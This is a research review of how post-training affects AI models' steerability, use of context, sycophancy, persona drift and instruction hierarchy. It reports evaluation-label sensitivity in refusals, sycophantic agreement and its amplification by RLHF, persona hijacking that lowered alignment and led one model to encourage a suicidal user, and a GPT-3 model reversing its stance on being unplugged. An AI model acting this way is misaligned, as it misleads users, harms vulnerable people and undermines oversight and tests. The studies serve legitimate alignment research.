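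Training weakened instruction-following much less in free text than in multiple-choice answers. When the instruction called for the side opposed by training, the free-text rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the average answer still favoured the instructed side. Near the end of training, the model could still argue for that side in free text, even though it picked the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question when told to do the opposite. Since the team trained only on multiple-choice questions, part of this failure may be specific to that format.

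After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini favoured the trained side almost completely at every setting of β. Its steerability and recognition fell below 25 percent with the weakest KL penalty (β = 20) but stayed above 80 percent with the strongest (β = 0.5). Preference training can therefore give a model a strong default while preserving most of its ability to depart from it.

With RLHF, the final rate of choosing the trained side rose from 52 percent at β = 5 to 92 percent at β = 1,000. Steerability on multiple-choice questions fell during training at every setting, and faster when the penalty was weaker. Free-text steerability ended between about 4.3 and 5.5, lower than after SFT, but a weaker penalty did not make it worse. The models trained with β = 10 and β = 20 ended less steerable than the β = 1,000 models.

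The form of the KL penalty may explain this odd result. Dierking and colleagues calculated it only from the relative probabilities of the two answer options, so it did not stop the rest of the model's output from drifting. After training at β = 10, the models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13 percent, and the judge accepted 69 percent of their free-text answers as valid. Ordinary RLHF applies the penalty to whole responses and might do less damage, so these runs are only weak evidence that RLHF harms free-text steerability more than SFT does.

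The team also tested what happens when raters disagree, by reversing the preference on a random share of the training questions. With a quarter reversed, the models chose the majority's side 93 percent of the time at β = 1,000, about the same as with unanimous raters. The reward models had learned to prefer the majority's side on nearly every question, so a preference held by a quarter of raters can disappear from a model's default. With 45 percent reversed, the models still chose the majority's side 70 percent of the time.

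### "Can't" and "won't"

A model that does not follow an instruction to take the opposing side may be unable to identify the answer the instruction calls for, or may identify it but not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. They count a failure as "won't" if the model recognises both sides of a question but does not follow both, and as "can't" if it neither recognises both nor follows both.

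Most failures were of the "can't" kind. Recognition and steerability fell at similar rates, and a model that failed to recognise the two sides of a test question could rarely be steered on that question. The team then trained the Llama models damaged by SFT only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. As the table shows, this *recognition tuning* restored both recognition and steerability, and the models mostly kept their trained default.

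Despite these failures, the models may still have been able to recognise the difference between the options. The recognition questions also offer two options marked A and B, so a model that had learned always to pick the individualist option would fail them even if it understood the difference. The free-text results suggest that the models retained some of that understanding, and their quick recovery is easier to explain if training hid the knowledge rather than erased it. However, Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

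Their second dataset uses Pew Research Center survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, hold opposing majority views. On the political questions, one-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent even though it raised recognition from 13 to 33 percent. Recognition tuning again raised both, steerability to 66 percent and recognition to 64 percent. Training on recognition therefore seems to help, but failure to recognise the opposing view cannot fully explain the loss of steerability.

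### What one-sided training implies for deployed models

The training prompts in these experiments were deliberately one-sided. Each told the model to answer from the perspective it would normally take, and the correct answer was always on the same side, so the model never saw an instruction that made the other answer correct. This is an extreme version of the reward that always favours A in the earlier paediatric nurses example, which would lead us to expect a loss of steerability.

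SFT produced the loss as readily as the preference methods did, so the result counts against any training signal that ignores the context, not preference training in particular. A developer could avoid such a signal with either method by including prompts that call for different answers.

Deployed models also learn from many objectives at once, including following instructions. Dierking and colleagues say their experiment does not represent such models. GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training when they started, and it was highly steerable on the CDEval questions. A model can therefore be steerable after full commercial post-training, at least on everyday choices that few people find offensive.

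That steerability was a response to a very forceful prompt. The system prompt in the multiple-choice test said that the stated principle "overrides every other consideration" and that any answer inconsistent with it was wrong. An operator who wrote only "our readers value group loyalty" might get less compliance, and the experiment didn't measure how often an ordinary prompt like that would produce the opposing answer.

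The team ran each configuration only once, so they cannot say how much the results vary by chance. After training, many models also assigned little probability to either answer letter, which makes comparing the two less reliable. This does not seem to explain the main result for SFT, because steerability was also at most 0.9 percent in the six Llama models that still assigned the two letters together at least 80 percent of the probability.

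### Contexts that contradict what the model knows

A context can also contradict a fact the model learned in pretraining. Suppose the nurses' hospital has changed its protocol, and the system prompt gives a dose that differs from the one in most textbooks. The model should use the new dose.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, measured at several points during instruction tuning (here, SFT) how often models follow a context that contradicts their default. They tuned Llama, Mistral and Pythia models on the common datasets Tülu, Alpaca and UltraChat. Reliance on the context first rose and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. In Llama-2-7B, the rate of following the context rose from 30 percent before tuning to 60 percent partway through, then fell to about 35 percent.

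The fall still happened when the team removed any overlap between the tuning data and the test questions, so it was not due to models memorising facts in the tuning data. It also happened when every training example came with a context.

Goyal and colleagues trace the model's eventual shift away from the context to training examples whose context repeats facts the model has already learned. Early in training, the examples that cannot be answered without the context have the highest loss, so training shifts attention towards the context. Once the model handles those, it can reduce its loss further on the other examples by using facts it has already learned, and attention moves away from the context again. A question about the capital of France with an encyclopaedia paragraph attached would have this effect, because the model can answer it without the paragraph.

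This mechanism needs no preference judgments. It could also occur during preference training if the preferred answers rarely depend on the context, but Goyal and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning.

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the ability to use the context survives instruction fine-tuning. The researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked models to retrieve it. Most of the eight tuned models did worse than their base versions, but performance recovered when the researchers removed the chat template, in some cases exceeding the base model's. Llama-2-13B-Chat found 92.1 percent of the key words with the template and 95.8 percent without it. With the template, the tuned models paid less attention to text marked as the user's. Manually raising that attention recovered part of the loss on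 this task but slightly reduced performance on a harder task that combined reading with arithmetic.

Some resistance to the context is desirable. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and tuned models from three families when the context contained a false statement. When the statement was merely asserted, tuned models were much less likely than base models to accept it, and more often declined to give either answer. When a coherent passage supported the statement, the difference almost disappeared, and both kinds of model accepted it 88 to 100 percent of the time. Tuning had made the models more sceptical of unsupported claims without making them less able to use the context. The hospital might therefore do better to include the text of its new protocol than to state only the new dose.

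Training can increase reliance on the context. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained on examples with a context attend to it more and draw less on their own knowledge. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found the same benefit in Qwen3 models of several sizes when the context supported the right answer. But more context in the training examples generally made the models less accurate when the context was missing or wrong.

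More selective remedies have had modest success. Goyal and colleagues added training examples whose context contradicted known facts, but this helped only on tasks similar to those examples. Wang and colleagues attached a marker to the training prompts whose answers depended most on the context. Adding the same marker at test time improved performance on tasks that need the context without harming general instruction following, though someone still has to decide when to add it.

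### Training for adaptation

Sterken and Kirkpatrick propose letting users customise a model's persona, making the weight of each norm depend on the context, and letting models suggest exceptions to their own norms. These features would work only if the model responded to such adjustments. Three training methods aim to preserve or restore this kind of ability.

**Spectrum Tuning.** Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on tasks that require adaptation:

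1. They took a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and put its description at the start of the text. In a fifth of cases they left the description out.
2. They added many examples from the same source in random order.
3. They trained the model to predict each output from the description and the examples before it. The loss covered only the outputs, apart from the first one when there was no description to predict it from.

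The model learns from early outputs to spread its probability over all plausible answers, and from later ones to narrow those answers down using the examples. The method uses the ordinary SFT loss and no preference judgments.

On new tasks, the resulting models had a lower loss than their base versions in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Accuracy was the same in ten, better in three and worse in two, so the method improved the models' probabilities more than their choices. It also worked on models that had already had ordinary post-training. With the average multiple-choice loss after standard Spectrum Tuning set to 1, the loss was 1.19 for the base models and 2.62 for the post-trained models. Spectrum Tuning on about 39,000 training sequences lowered the post-trained models' loss to 1.08, largely undoing whatever post-training had done to their steerability.

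Spectrum-tuned models often ignored explicit instructions such as "in five words", and they usually scored lower than ordinary tuned models on general capability tests. They were better at inferring a pattern from examples but worse at following instructions exactly, and an assistant for the nurses would need to do both.

**Recognition tuning** is simpler, since it needs only pairs of answers and a label for the view each one expresses. In the CDEval experiments, it worked about as well on topics absent from training as on topics included in it. But it can damage a model's output. The judge accepted only 87 percent of the free-text answers as valid on average, and only 21 percent for one of the 12 copies. Dierking and colleagues used it to repair models they had damaged on purpose, and have not shown that it would help a deployed assistant.

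**Stance-distribution matching.** This method, also from Dierking and colleagues, changes the RLHF objective so that no chosen perspective disappears from the default. The developer specifies a target q for how often each perspective should appear. If p_π is how often each one does appear in the model's answers, training maximises

E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/η) KL(p_π ‖ q)

The last term penalises a mix of perspectives that is far from the target, and a smaller η makes this penalty stronger. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best solution gives perspective s a share proportional to

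p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α, where α = β/(β + η)

and that it leaves the distribution of answers within each perspective as ordinary RLHF would have it. Suppose ordinary RLHF would take one side 98 percent of the time, the target is an even split, and β equals η, so that α is one half. The two shares are then proportional to √(0.98 × 0.5) = 0.7 and √(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1, which gives 87.5 and 12.5 percent.

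The added term also limits how far training can exaggerate a small majority. In the earlier example of a 55 percent majority among raters, the majority side's share would approach 55 percent as β grows, instead of 100 percent. This assumes an even target, η fixed at 1, and the same reward for all answers on the same side.

One language model judge identifies the prompts that involve the chosen value, and another rates the position each sampled answer takes. The team tried the method in two runs, each rewarding one side of one dimension and setting a target for another. In the first run, the model's average probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 percent, and the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82 to 91 percent and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

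These runs tested only the default. A system that gave the nurses a dose half the time would still fail them. The implementation also matches the target over all relevant prompts combined, so a model could meet the target by taking one side on every travel question and the other on every school question. Dierking and colleagues suggest combining the method with recognition tuning.

None of these methods uses preference pairs whose order reverses with the context, such as a pair in which the answer with the dose is preferred only under the nurses' prompt. Training one copy of an SFT model on such pairs with DPO, and another on only the preferred answers with SFT, would show whether models learn this kind of adaptation better from comparisons than from demonstrations.

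## Responding to situations that are implied rather than stated

If a mother types "He's gone stiff and he won't look at me", a model that answers well has to infer that her words could describe a seizure, determine whether that possibility matters for the answer, and determine how much to change its answer as a result. A system prompt saying "The user may be a frightened parent, so put first aid first" would have settled all three in advance.

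The size of the change should depend on how harmful each possible mistake is, as well as how likely it is. Suppose that one such message in 20 describes a seizure and the rest describe a sulking toddler. If giving first-aid advice needlessly does 1 unit of harm and missing a seizure does 100, then giving the advice has an expected harm of 0.95 and leaving it out has an expected harm of 5. The advice is worth giving whenever the chance of a seizure is above 1 in 101, but a model that wrote only for the most likely situation would discuss tantrums and leave the advice out.

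On the Bayesian account, predicting text gives a model direct practice at estimating how likely each possible situation is. It gives less practice at weighing how bad each mistake would be, because this affects the training text only through how people happened to reply. Demonstrations and preference judgments can both convey which mistakes are worse, so post-training plausibly helps, but the improvement may not require preference training.

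### Requests labelled as tests

In their Olmo 3 7B pilot, Burnat and Davidson tested how models respond to a label that presents a request as a safety evaluation, a live user's message or a standalone request, but gives no instruction. The 20 requests ranged from making a firearm untraceable to summarising *Pride and Prejudice*. Each came in two wordings, and the base and Instruct models answered every prompt seven times, giving 840 responses per model.

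The label describes the situation but does not specify how the answer should change. Developers would probably want no change, since a safety test is informative only if a model behaves the same way during the test as it does with real users. In the table, "harmful help" means the response provided the harmful information requested.

| Framing | Refusals, base | Refusals, tuned | Harmful help, base | Harmful help, tuned |
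|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25.7% | 59.3% | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| Live user | 36.4% | 55.0% | 20.4% | 7.1% |
| Standalone | 25.7% | 47.5% | 19.6% | 6.4% |

The base model gave harmful help most often under the evaluation framing, and refused no more often there than for standalone requests. Post-training raised the refusal rate most under the evaluation framing, by 33.6 percentage points, compared with 18.6 for live users and 21.8 for standalone requests. The ranking is the same for the odds of refusal, which rose by factors of 4.2, 2.1 and 2.6 respectively. The finished model therefore still reacted to the evaluation label, but with more caution instead of less.

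Several features of the pilot make these numbers fragile:

- A single request produced 29 of the tuned model's 48 harmful responses.
- About half of the tuned model's outputs on the more harmful requests were empty, and the judge's instructions counted an empty output as a refusal.
- The judge had to choose between refusal, harmful help, continuing the prompt as a template, and irrelevance. None of these fits a good answer to a harmless request.
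- The label mentioned safety as well as evaluation, so the tuned model may have reacted to the word "safety" rather than to being tested.

The reversal also does not seem to be a general effect of tuning. Tuned Mistral, Phi and Llama models refused 7.1 to 19.6 points less often under the evaluation framing than under the live one, and the Olmo base model also refused less often under the evaluation framing. Burnat and Davidson suspect that Olmo 3's preference data caused the reversal, but they did not examine the data. The checkpoints after SFT and DPO are public, so running the same requests on them could show at which stage the reversal appeared.

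### Reading the history of a game

People who play a repeated game respond to things that nobody states, such as whether the other player has been fair so far. Shapira and colleagues measured how well 120 base models and their tuned versions predict such responses, using 10,050 decisions by human players. One game was a bargaining game, in which two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. Another was a persuasion game, in which a seller who profits from every sale recommends products of varying quality to a buyer for 20 rounds. The others were a price negotiation and two repeated games with two choices per round, including the prisoner's dilemma.

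At each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the game so far, then correlated the probabilities it assigned to the permitted choices with the players' actual choices. They also tested the models on one-shot games and on choices between lotteries. The table counts the pairs in which each kind of model predicted better.

| Setting | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
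| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The one-shot games and lotteries come from different datasets, which could explain part of the contrast. But the same reversal appears within the repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, before there was any history, the tuned model predicted better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 pairs and the tuned model in 4. Negotiation and persuasion followed the same pattern, though the tuned models had a smaller first-round lead.

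Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people approve of. Players retaliate and bear grudges, and raters seldom reward a model for recommending either. In one-shot games, where there is nothing to retaliate for, people stay closer to the textbook answer, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Tuned models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, base models' at 0.28, and human choices at 0.62.

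Two simpler explanations fit the results less well. If tuning had merely damaged the models, they should have done worse on the one-shot games and lotteries too. Overconfidence should also have hurt them there, because the target was the share of people making each choice, which is often far from 0 or 100 percent. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not help, and the base model still won by 105 to 3 across bargaining and negotiation. This counts against a third explanation, that tuned models predict what they would do themselves unless someone asks for a prediction about people.

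This is strong evidence that post-training as a whole makes models worse at predicting how people react to a shared history. It does not show that the tuned models respond to people less appropriately, since a good adviser should foresee a business partner's anger without recommending revenge. But a model that fails to foresee that anger will give worse advice on how to word the next offer.

### Details that change a moral judgment

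In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied the details of 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One variant adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages the reader's own family. None of the variants includes instructions on how much weight to give the new detail.

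The 22 models, all tuned, answered each version 60 times, with different question formats and both orders of the options. Nearly all became more willing to break the rule, most of them by 5 to 15 percentage points. How strictly a model followed rules in the original dilemmas did not predict how far it shifted.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Like the models, people became more willing to break the rule, but different details affected them most. Their answers shifted by 12.2 points when the victim was someone close, 10.5 points when the text described suffering, and 8.3 points when it spelled out the consequences. For most models, spelling out the consequences had the largest effect. On dilemmas about killing, for example, the models shifted by an average of 10.1 points for consequences, 4.7 for suffering and 4.1 for closeness.

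The added consequences were often already implied. For example, anyone who reads that killing the gang's leader is the only way to save the hostages can infer that it might prevent innocent deaths. The result may therefore mean that models rely more than people do on having such consequences stated. This interpretation is tentative because the variants also differ in length and wording.

Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift their answers as people did when the dilemmas were varied. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65 percent of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes 2.5, a version of Mistral 7B, on only 35 percent. Yet OpenHermes's shifts tracked people's more closely for all but the family variants, with correlations of 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for suffering, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. OpenHermes has had supervised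 fine-tuning but no preference training of its own, so human-like shifts do not seem to require preference training. Some of this may be luck, since there were 20 dilemmas and many models to choose from. OpenHermes may also have picked up habits from a preference-trained model through synthetic training examples.

The study includes no base models, so it cannot show whether post-training increased or reduced the shifts. It also has no variants that add a morally irrelevant detail, which makes it hard to tell how much of a shift comes from moral relevance and how much from simply having extra text.

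Early tests on OpenAI's GPT-3 models show why that check matters. Researchers asked the models about their values and personality, either directly or after an exchange in which the assistant had written an unrelated poem, first-person story, satire or opinion piece. In one example, a model that had supported a plan to unplug it answered no after writing an anxious poem.

The five models had different amounts of fine-tuning. First-person stories made an earlier model, text-davinci-001, less likely to endorse rule-based ethics, while stories, poems, satires and opinion pieces all made the later text-davinci-003 more likely to endorse it. On questions about conscientiousness, the more heavily tuned models varied less between contexts, as expected if tuning had strengthened a default, but this did not hold for every trait. The models also differed in ways other than tuning, and most traits had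 only 20 questions. The tests are therefore mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that ordinary context can change a model's answers when it should not.

### Adapting too much to the user's opinion

A user's opinion is part of the context that a good answer takes into account. If a father writes "I think he's just having a tantrum", the model should address that belief and explain how to tell a tantrum from a seizure, but it should not call the episode a tantrum just because he does. That would be *sycophancy*, an excessive form of adaptation in which the user's view changes the substance of an answer that should have stayed the same.

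*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* looks for the parts of a model that cause it. The paper uses multiple-choice science and medicine questions that a model answers correctly until the user says something like "I believe the answer is (B)". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least one wrong opinion changed the answer to 32.8 percent of the questions that the model reliably got right. The researchers found the attention heads involved by *patching*:

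1. They ran the model without the opinion and recorded what each head added to the vector at the last position of the prompt.
2. They ran it again with the opinion, replacing one head's output with the recorded one.
3. They measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the correct answer, on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

One group of attention heads, before layer 17, carried the user's opinion. Another group, from layer 17 onwards, retrieved an answer whether or not the user had given an opinion. On questions where the model had always given in to the user, patching the four strongest early heads together reduced agreement with the user from 100 to 13.5 percent.

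The early heads did more than copy a letter, since eight of the ten strongest were the same whether the user named an option or described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element". When the user asked only "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four, and some of the heads involved seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Giving in to a stated opinion and giving in to doubt therefore appear to be partly separate processes, which training could affect differently.

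The researchers repeated the patching on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both models. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. The average effect of its ten strongest late heads barely differed, at 0.118 in the tuned model and 0.117 in the base model.

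The doubling probably overstates the general change, because the researchers picked the heads that were strongest after tuning. Across all the early heads, the effect in the tuned model rose by 1.33 for each unit of effect in the base model. The prompts also differed from ordinary conversation. Because "I" and "you" have no fixed referents for a base model, the researchers gave both models a bare assertion, "The answer is (B)". In ordinary documents, such a sentence is good evidence about what comes next, so pretraining rewarded the base model for following it.

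Sycophancy thus appears to build on the ability to use earlier claims to predict later ones, which models learn in pretraining. Post-training strengthened the heads responsible in this model, but we can't tell from the comparison which stage did so. SFT is a serious candidate, since Gupta and colleagues found that irrelevant cues overturned OLMo 2's correct answers more than ten times as often after SFT as before it.

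### How RLHF can amplify sycophancy

Preference training has its own route to the same failing, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. (Itai Shapira, who led this work, is not the Eilam Shapira who led the study of games.) They start from the optimum of the RLHF objective, which multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βr). Suppose a user holds a false belief and the starting model agrees with it with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

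p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If m₁ is 3 and m₀ is 1, a starting agreement rate of 20 percent rises to 43 percent, but a starting rate of 1 percent rises to just 2.9 percent. A model that is unsure of the facts is therefore more easily pushed into agreement than one that is already confident of them.

When training pressure is weak, the model shifts toward agreeing or correcting depending on which kind of response has the higher average reward. The gap between the averages comes from comparisons in which a rater chose between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it equals the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing response, which is not the same as how often raters prefer it. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the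 tenth, which is dangerous, wins 1 percent of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54 percent of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The learned reward slightly favours correction because raters' strong disapproval of the dangerous response outweighs their mild preference for the other nine.

The bias need not favour either side of a question. A rater who likes supportive answers may reward a model for agreeing with one father that his son is having a tantrum and with another that an identical episode is a seizure. This reward does harm by following the context too closely, unlike the reward in the earlier example of the paediatric nurses, which ignored it. Preference data in which the preferred answer changes with the user will teach a model to adapt, but the adaptation is only as appropriate as the raters' reasons for changing their preference.

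To see how common such rewards are, Itai Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an objection to the correct answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and correction did on the majority. The two sets of responses were generated with different system prompts, so some of the gap may reflect a more encouraging style rather than agreement itself.

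They then had an instruction-tuned model generate several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the theory, but it is not a demanding test, because a reward that favours agreement will tend to select responses that agree. The result does show that a gap measured on one model's responses predicted the direction of change for another's.

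A model trained with the RLHF algorithm PPO was more sycophantic on the full set of prompts than the corresponding SFT model. This is the most relevant result for the role of preference training because the comparison starts after SFT and so comes closest to isolating the preference stage. The studies of framing, games and attention heads compare base models with finished ones, so they cannot separate preference training from SFT. However, the result rests on a single pair of models, and the measured reward gaps don't fully explain the increase in sycophancy, since the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Agreement may have risen more on the minority of prompts than it fell on the rest, or a few very high scores may have mattered more than the averages.

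Itai Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop preference training from increasing sycophancy. The change subtracts a penalty of (1/β) log(m₁/m₀) from each response that agrees with a false belief, whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. In the example above, with β = 1, the penalty is 1.1 points and brings the rate of agreement back from 43 to 20 percent. The penalty removes only the sycophancy that preference training added, so any from SFT would remain. It also requires reliably detecting both the user's mistake and the model's agreement with it, which is difficult when the user only hints at a belief. Shapira and colleagues have not yet trained a model with the penalty.

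Having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the responses might reduce the problem. The writer may share a misconception in the prompt, and so prefer a response that repeats it. Itai Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained on writers' judgments of responses to their own prompts are more sycophantic than models trained on other people's judgments. A direct test would collect both kinds of judgment on the same pairs of responses and train one copy of an SFT model on each.

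## Staying steady when contexts accumulate or conflict

In a long conversation such as the one on the nurse's phone, a model has to keep following the operator's instructions for forty messages, and then work out whether they still apply when her ten-year-old starts typing.

Conversations like this one supply the best argument for training over prompting. It has two premises:

- **Later text can displace behaviour that only a prompt holds in place.** On the Bayesian account, everything after a prompt is further evidence, which can outweigh it. If a prompt puts the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of a careful assistant, and each later exchange halves them, seven exchanges are enough to reverse them. No message can edit the model's weights.
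- **A base model has no trained rule about whose text has authority.** It receives the operator's instructions, the user's messages and a pasted web page as parts of one document. An operator can write "ignore later instructions that contradict these", but a later sentence can contradict that one too.

Even if both premises are true, the training a model needs might not involve preference judgments. The first premise is also limited, because if training only changes the starting odds, enough contrary text can still outweigh that training's effect.

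### Prompted and trained personas

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested the first premise on three small tuned models. They gave each model 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving, once through a system prompt and once through fine-tuning. The models then answered 500 prompts that ended with an instruction to drop any role-play and respond as their real selves. A classifier predicted the persona from each answer.

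Prompted personas often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant, while fine-tuned ones were the most persistent on average. This supports the premise, but the test favours fine-tuning because the added instruction tells the model to behave as it would by default, and fine-tuning had changed that default. A fine-tuned model that stayed sarcastic was arguably following the instruction.

### Drift in long conversations

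*Persona drift* is a model's movement away from its assigned or trained character during a conversation. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of chatting with itself. They suspected the cause was attention decay, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes as the system prompt losing influence as the conversation grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 500-token system prompt would get half of it in a 1,000-token window but only 1 percent in a 50,000-token window.

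In practice, attention is far from even. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy based on this idea in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. They used a method from Li, Liu and colleagues to raise the attention that models pay to the system prompt, but none of the settings they tried improved performance much.

Drift does not always increase with length either. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, gave 23 models the context of a real coding session, copied at 12 points, and then asked them unrelated questions such as which programming language they liked best. The control was meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to an assistant's usual impersonal manner. Seventeen models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

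When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had a similar effect. A reminder of about 78 tokens largely restored the model's usual manner, but so did repeating the instructions.

The size of the drift is uncertain because the averages from five judge models differed even in sign. The drift also varies between developers' models. In a later round of tests in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

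Naming a favourite language after hours of shared debugging may not be a failing, but disobeying a format instruction more clearly is. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction, four Anthropic models complied less often after the coding session than after the filler, and several models from other developers wrote much longer outputs. Newer models often did almost perfectly on such tasks.

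### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant's character inside tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They had each model answer 240 questions in the role of each of 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and again as itself.
2. They averaged the model's internal activations over its answers, which gave vectors for the characters and one for the default assistant.
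3. They subtracted the average character vector from the assistant's vector.

The resulting direction, the *Assistant Axis*, measures how assistant-like the model's current state is. The consultant and reviewer roles lie near the assistant end, and the ghost and bard roles lie near the other.

Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the tuned Gemma's answers through its base version and found nearly the same main dimensions of variation between characters. They also added the tuned models' axes to the activations of the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B as the base models completed openings such as "My job is to". When pushed towards the assistant's end of the axis, the base models described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious purpose less often.

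Post-training therefore appears to build the assistant from helpful human characters that the model could already represent, and to add features such as being an AI. But a base model that can represent the assistant when given a tuned model's answers may not be able to stay in that character by itself.

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subjects. The tuned models stayed near the assistant's end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. This looks more like adaptation to each message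 than a gradual loss of the original instructions.

Such adaptation can go badly wrong. In one simulated conversation, Llama did not treat a distressed user's suicidal hints as an emergency and encouraged them. More generally, the further a model's first answer fell from the assistant's end, the more often it answered a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The frightened parent is also an emotional user, so the assistant may be at its least steady in that conversation.

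Lu and colleagues then stabilised the models with *activation capping*, which changes an activation vector h as follows:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length one, τ is 5 and the position has dropped to 3. The formula adds 2v, which brings the position back to 5. It leaves positions above 5 unchanged.

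Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful persona by nearly 60 percent, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. None of these tests involved a legitimate role far from the assistant, so capping might also block adaptation that users want.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the assistant's character. But they measured drift only in tuned models, so their results do not show how much steadier a tuned model is than a prompted base model.

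### Facts that suggest another persona

Berczi and colleagues gave the tuned Llama 3.3 70B questions and first-person answers containing facts about Adolf Hitler's life, each harmless in itself, such as his birthplace or his taste in music. With about six of these facts in its context, the model identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers to biographical questions, and with 15 it did so in nearly all of them.

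The change also spread to other subjects. A judge model rated the alignment of the model's answers from 0 to 100. With about ten facts, the score fell from about 92 to 53 on five unrelated questions that were particularly sensitive to the persona, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

Other models were more resistant. GPT-4.1 came to identify as Hitler about 90 percent of the time, but its alignment score was still between 70 and 80 with 32 facts. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) also found that a persona can change a model's choices as well as its tone. When they prompted Gemma 3 27B to be evil, its preferences between tasks had a slight negative correlation with its usual ones.

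Llama may have been role-playing. In an informal replication, its responses often noted that the questions seemed to build a profile of someone. But the facts included no request to role-play, and post-training had not taught the model to do so only when asked.

Training can also make a persona hard to displace. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts, then tried to restore the usual assistant by putting ordinary AI answers in its context. These answers recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14 percent after five. This supports the first premise, and the training was SFT, which used no preference judgments.

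In another experiment, the context mixed facts about Hitler inside special tags with untagged answers from an ordinary assistant. Llama answered as Hitler when the next question had the tags, and stayed closer to the assistant when it did not. Text alone can therefore make a tuned model keep two roles apart in one conversation, as it would need to on a phone shared by a nurse and her daughter. In this experiment, however, the tags showed which role applied.

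### Ranking the sources of instructions

The second premise concerns authority, and developers now train models directly on whose instructions take priority. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the *instruction hierarchy* in 2024 and, according to Mu and colleagues, used SFT and RLHF to train models to follow it. The current version ranks system messages first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages, and finally text from tools, such as web pages.

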